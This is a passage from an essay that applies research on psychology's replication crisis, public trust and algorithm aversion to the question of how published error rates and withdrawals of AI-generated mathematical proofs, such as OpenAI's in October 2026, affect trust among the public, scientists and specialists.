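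Gilbert and colleagues reported that replications succeeded 59.7 percent of the time when the original authors had endorsed the plan, compared with 15.4 percent when they hadn't. Unfaithful replications could explain this difference, but Gilbert and colleagues acknowledged that authors who privately doubted their own findings may also have been less willing to endorse a plan.

In *Response to Comment on "Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science"*, Anderson, Bahník and colleagues (2016) objected to drawing causal conclusions from correlations like this one. They thought the data allowed both optimistic and pessimistic conclusions but didn't yet justify either. The psychologist Lakens (2016) called the confidence-interval measure "basically impossible to interpret" and thought nobody could know how many replications should have failed by chance.

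An error rate for AI proofs would be easier to agree on than a failure rate for psychology studies, because referees don't have to collect new data and First Proof's referees almost always reached the same verdict. A company could still make its error rate look lower by choosing which results to count in the total.

### What people did with the news

Anvari and Lakens (2018), in *The Replicability Crisis and Public Trust in Psychological Science*, surveyed 1,129 people, mostly Europeans. One group read about failed replications. A second also read about questionable research practices, and a third read about both and about proposed reforms. All three groups trusted past psychological research less than a control group did.

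The group that had read about reforms trusted future research significantly less than the control group did, but the first two groups did not. *No harm in being self-corrective* describes three possible explanations for this kind of backfire. People may have been surprised that psychologists weren't already doing what the reforms called for, or they may have thought the reforms too weak. The difference may also have come from how the texts began, since the one about reforms opened with the failures.

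Wingen's doctoral dissertation, *Trust in Science*, reprints five studies by Wingen, Berkessel and Englich (2020), each with about 270 to 300 paid online workers. In the first, participants read a short description of the replication project and guessed how many of the 100 findings had replicated. The average guess was 61. Participants who guessed higher also tended to trust psychologists more, but this correlation doesn't show that one caused the other.

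The other four studies were experiments. Participants read that 39, 61 or 83 of the findings had replicated, sometimes with further information. They then rated statements such as "I trust the psychological science community to do what is right" from 1 to 7. The table shows the average ratings but omits the group in the second study that read the figure 61, which averaged 4.94.

| Study | Read only that 39 replicated | Read that 39 replicated, and more | Read that 83 replicated |
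|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.63 | – | 5.26 |
| 3 | 4.66 | 4.80 (psychology is now more transparent) | 5.27 |
| 4 | 4.76 | 4.80 (hidden differences between studies caused the failures); 4.45 (bad research practices caused them) | – |
| 5 | 4.35 | 4.32 (reforms didn't help); 4.54 (reforms raised the figure to 83) | – |

In studies 2 and 3, people who read the low figure trusted psychologists less than people who read the high one, by a moderate margin of about half a standard deviation. If you picked one person from each group at random, the one who had read the high figure would be more trusting about 64 percent of the time. Even the people who read the low figure rated their trust above the middle of the scale.

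None of the attempts to repair trust had a statistically significant effect. Reading about greater transparency raised trust by an estimated 0.11 standard deviations. The confidence interval runs from −0.18 to 0.39, so the true effect could be anything from a slight further loss of trust to a recovery of most of what was lost. Wingen accepts that larger studies might find small but useful effects.

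People who read that bad research practices had caused the failed replications trusted psychologists less than people who read that hidden differences between studies had caused them. An AI company might therefore be tempted to give the most flattering explanation for its errors, which would be another false claim if the real cause was that nobody had checked the proofs.

In study 5, some participants read about the original failures and then about a fictional second project, in which psychologists had reformed their methods and 83 of 100 recent findings replicated. Although this was about as full a recovery as a field could hope for, trust was only 0.19 points higher than among participants who read only about the failures. In the earlier studies, the gap in trust between the low and high figures was 0.6 points. The comparison is loose because the participants were different, but it suggests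 that a company that publishes a bad batch and then a good one shouldn't expect as much trust as if it had published only the good one.

*The “Replication Crisis” and Trust in Psychological Science* points out that studies like these used short texts, which may have told people too little about the failures and the reforms. Wingen makes a similar point and cites a study in which psychology students' attitudes to their subject stayed fairly stable after an hour-long lecture on the replication crisis. Most people who hear about errors in AI mathematics will read a headline and perhaps a few paragraphs, so short texts may be the more realistic test.

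### Worse than expected

Participants had guessed that 61 of the 100 findings would replicate, so 39 was worse than they expected and 83 was better. With a ten percent error rate, 90 of 100 proofs would be right, which is higher than any figure participants saw in these experiments. If people cared only about the rate, they should trust such a batch of proofs more than they trust psychology.

Most people expect a proof to be right, so they would probably be disappointed if only 90 of 100 AI proofs held up. The experiments on psychology's failed replications can't separate the effect of the replication rate on trust from the effect of disappointment, because they covered a single field and mostly didn't ask participants what they had expected. A similar experiment on mathematics would need to ask people how many AI proofs they expect to be right before telling them the actual number.

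A warning published with a release could lower readers' expectations. OpenAI's warning gave no number, so a reader could have expected two errors or two hundred.

### How many people had heard

*The New York Times* reported the 2015 replication results on its front page. Yet only 11 of the 271 participants in Wingen's first study, or 4 percent, had heard of the project. Only one of the 11 claimed to know the result, and thought 14 of the 100 findings had replicated. Wingen's participants were online workers, who aren't a representative sample of the public, but Mede and colleagues analysed a representative survey in Germany and also found that most people didn't know about the replication crisis. Most Germans saw attempts to repeat studies as a sign that science checks itself.

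The experiments therefore show how trust changes among people who hear the news, but most people don't hear it. If 4 percent of the public hear about a low replication rate and their trust falls by 0.6 points, average trust falls by 0.024 points on the seven-point scale. A survey would almost certainly miss a change that small.

News of errors in AI mathematics might spread further than news of psychology's failed replications. Psychologists don't advertise their journals to the public, whereas AI companies announce mathematical results to a worldwide audience and have critics eager to publicise their failures. Many people who hear that a company withdrew some proofs may never learn how many others it released, so they would react to the errors without knowing the error rate.

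### What admitting a mistake does to a reputation

Scientists who are wrong don't necessarily lose people's respect. Ebersole, Axt and Nosek (2016), in *Scientists’ Reputations Are Based on Getting It Right, Not Being Right*, asked 4,786 American adults to judge an imaginary Researcher X, who had published an interesting result. The participants rated X's ability and ethics, then did so again after reading about various things that might happen next. The table shows how much the ratings changed, in standard deviations.

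| What happened next | Ability | Ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Another researcher repeated the study and got the same result | +0.27 | +0.28 |
| X repeated the study, got a different result and published it | +0.26 | +0.44 |
| X repeated the study, got a different result and dismissed it | −0.34 | −0.29 |
| X moved on to other questions without following up | −0.50 | −0.40 |

Publishing a failed replication improved people's view of X's ability as much as publishing a successful one, and improved their view of X's ethics more. People became less confident that the original result was true, so they judged the result separately from the researcher. When another researcher failed to get the same result, X's reputation improved if X accepted that the original might be wrong or ran a new study to find out why. It fell most if X criticised the replication.

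Scientists seem to fear failed replications more than they should. Fetterman and Sassenberg (2015), in *The Reputational Consequences of Failed Replications and Wrongness Admission among Scientists*, asked 281 published scientists about imaginary failures. They overestimated how much a failed replication would damage a reputation, and thought better of colleagues who admitted they were wrong than of those who didn't. *No harm in being self-corrective* likewise found that the public trusted researchers more when they criticised their own work and said they intended to reform.

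These studies all used imaginary cases, but citations suggest that real scientists react similarly. *The Retraction Penalty* (Lu, Jin, Uzzi and Jones, 2013) compared the earlier papers of scientists who had a paper retracted with closely matched papers by other people. After the retraction, the earlier papers lost an average of 6.9 percent of their citations per year, but there was no such loss when the scientists had reported the error themselves. Voevodsky, who kept his high standing after publicising his own mistakes, fits this pattern.

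However, readers may have treated these authors less harshly because their mistakes were honest, not because they reported them. Authors who report their own errors have usually made honest mistakes, while many other retractions follow misconduct.

OpenAI's quick withdrawals in October 2026 look fairly good by these standards, but the release itself resembles the worst-rated behaviour in the table because the company left much of the follow-up to other people. Ebersole and colleagues warn that real situations are messier than their scenarios and that a conflict of interest, which a company selling the model obviously has, could change people's judgements. They also did not test how people judge someone who has to admit 72 mistakes, which might be seen as carelessness rather than honesty.

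### Watching an algorithm make mistakes

People may also judge a machine's errors more harshly than a person's. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to choose between a statistical model's forecasts and a human's, and paid them more if the forecasts they chose were accurate. People who had watched the model make forecasts, some of them wrong, were less likely to choose it than people who hadn't, even if they had seen it outperform the human. They lost confidence in the model faster than in a human who made the same mistake.

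If readers treat proofs the same way, they could trust AI systems less than mathematicians even if both had the same error rate. Some of that distrust might be reasonable, but participants in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments gave up money by avoiding the better forecaster.

In a 2018 follow-up, the same three researchers found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Mathematicians can change an AI-generated proof far more than that. They can repair a step, replace a lemma, or take one idea and discard the rest, which may make them more forgiving of errors than people who can only accept or reject the theorem.

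*Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that ordinary people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. This is consistent with the earlier result, because people can trust an algorithm at first and stop when they see it fail. Professional forecasters relied on the algorithm less than ordinary people did, which made their forecasts less accurate. Mathematicians could make the same mistake by refusing to read correct AI proofs.

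People have to decide whether to rely on a forecast before they can know if it is right, so the forecaster's record is the best available guide. Readers who can check a mathematical proof don't need to rely on its author's record.

### Three audiences for AI mathematics

None of the experiments described here measured what a known error rate does to trust in mathematical results. They are probably most relevant to the public's trust, because ordinary people can't check a proof any more than they can check a psychology experiment. Even for the public, the comparison is imperfect, because Wingen's participants rated a community of scientists, while news about a batch of AI proofs would also affect how people see a company.

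Another set of experiments in Wingen's dissertation suggests that an explanation of peer review can help the public distinguish reviewed results from unreviewed ones. People in Germany and the United States judged research findings from either preprints or peer-reviewed articles. Without an explanation of the difference, they found both equally credible. After reading that the preprints had not been peer-reviewed, they rated the preprint findings as less credible, and a short version of the explanation was enough.

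The labels on AI proofs probably need the same help. A "Lean" badge means nothing to someone who has never heard of Lean. It would be clearer to write that a computer has checked every step of one proof and that another hasn't had any independent check. People could then doubt the second proof more without losing confidence in the first.

Scientists in other fields who need to judge an individual psychology result have some clues. The Open Science Collaboration found that the strength of the original evidence was a better predictor of replication than the research teams' experience and expertise. Cognitive experiments from the journal *Psychological Science* also replicated more often, at 53 percent compared with 36 percent for the whole project.

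For AI mathematics, a faithful Lean proof is a much stronger clue than any of these. But a physicist has little basis for choosing between two manuscripts that both lack one, and may reasonably avoid both. Akerlof's lemons argument therefore applies more to these users than to specialists. After retractions, related papers by other scientists can similarly lose citations, and the field can attract less new research and funding. The losses are larger after misconduct than after honest mistakes, which gives a company another reason to be open about how its errors arose.

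Specialists can read the proofs that matter to them, but they may still care a lot about how a company behaves. Ebersole and colleagues asked 313 psychology researchers the same questions they had asked the public, and the two groups mostly agreed. The main difference was that the researchers were more forgiving of a scientist who published a result and moved on, though the scenario did not require them to do the missing checks themselves. They may have been more forgiving because they knew how strongly their profession rewards new findings.
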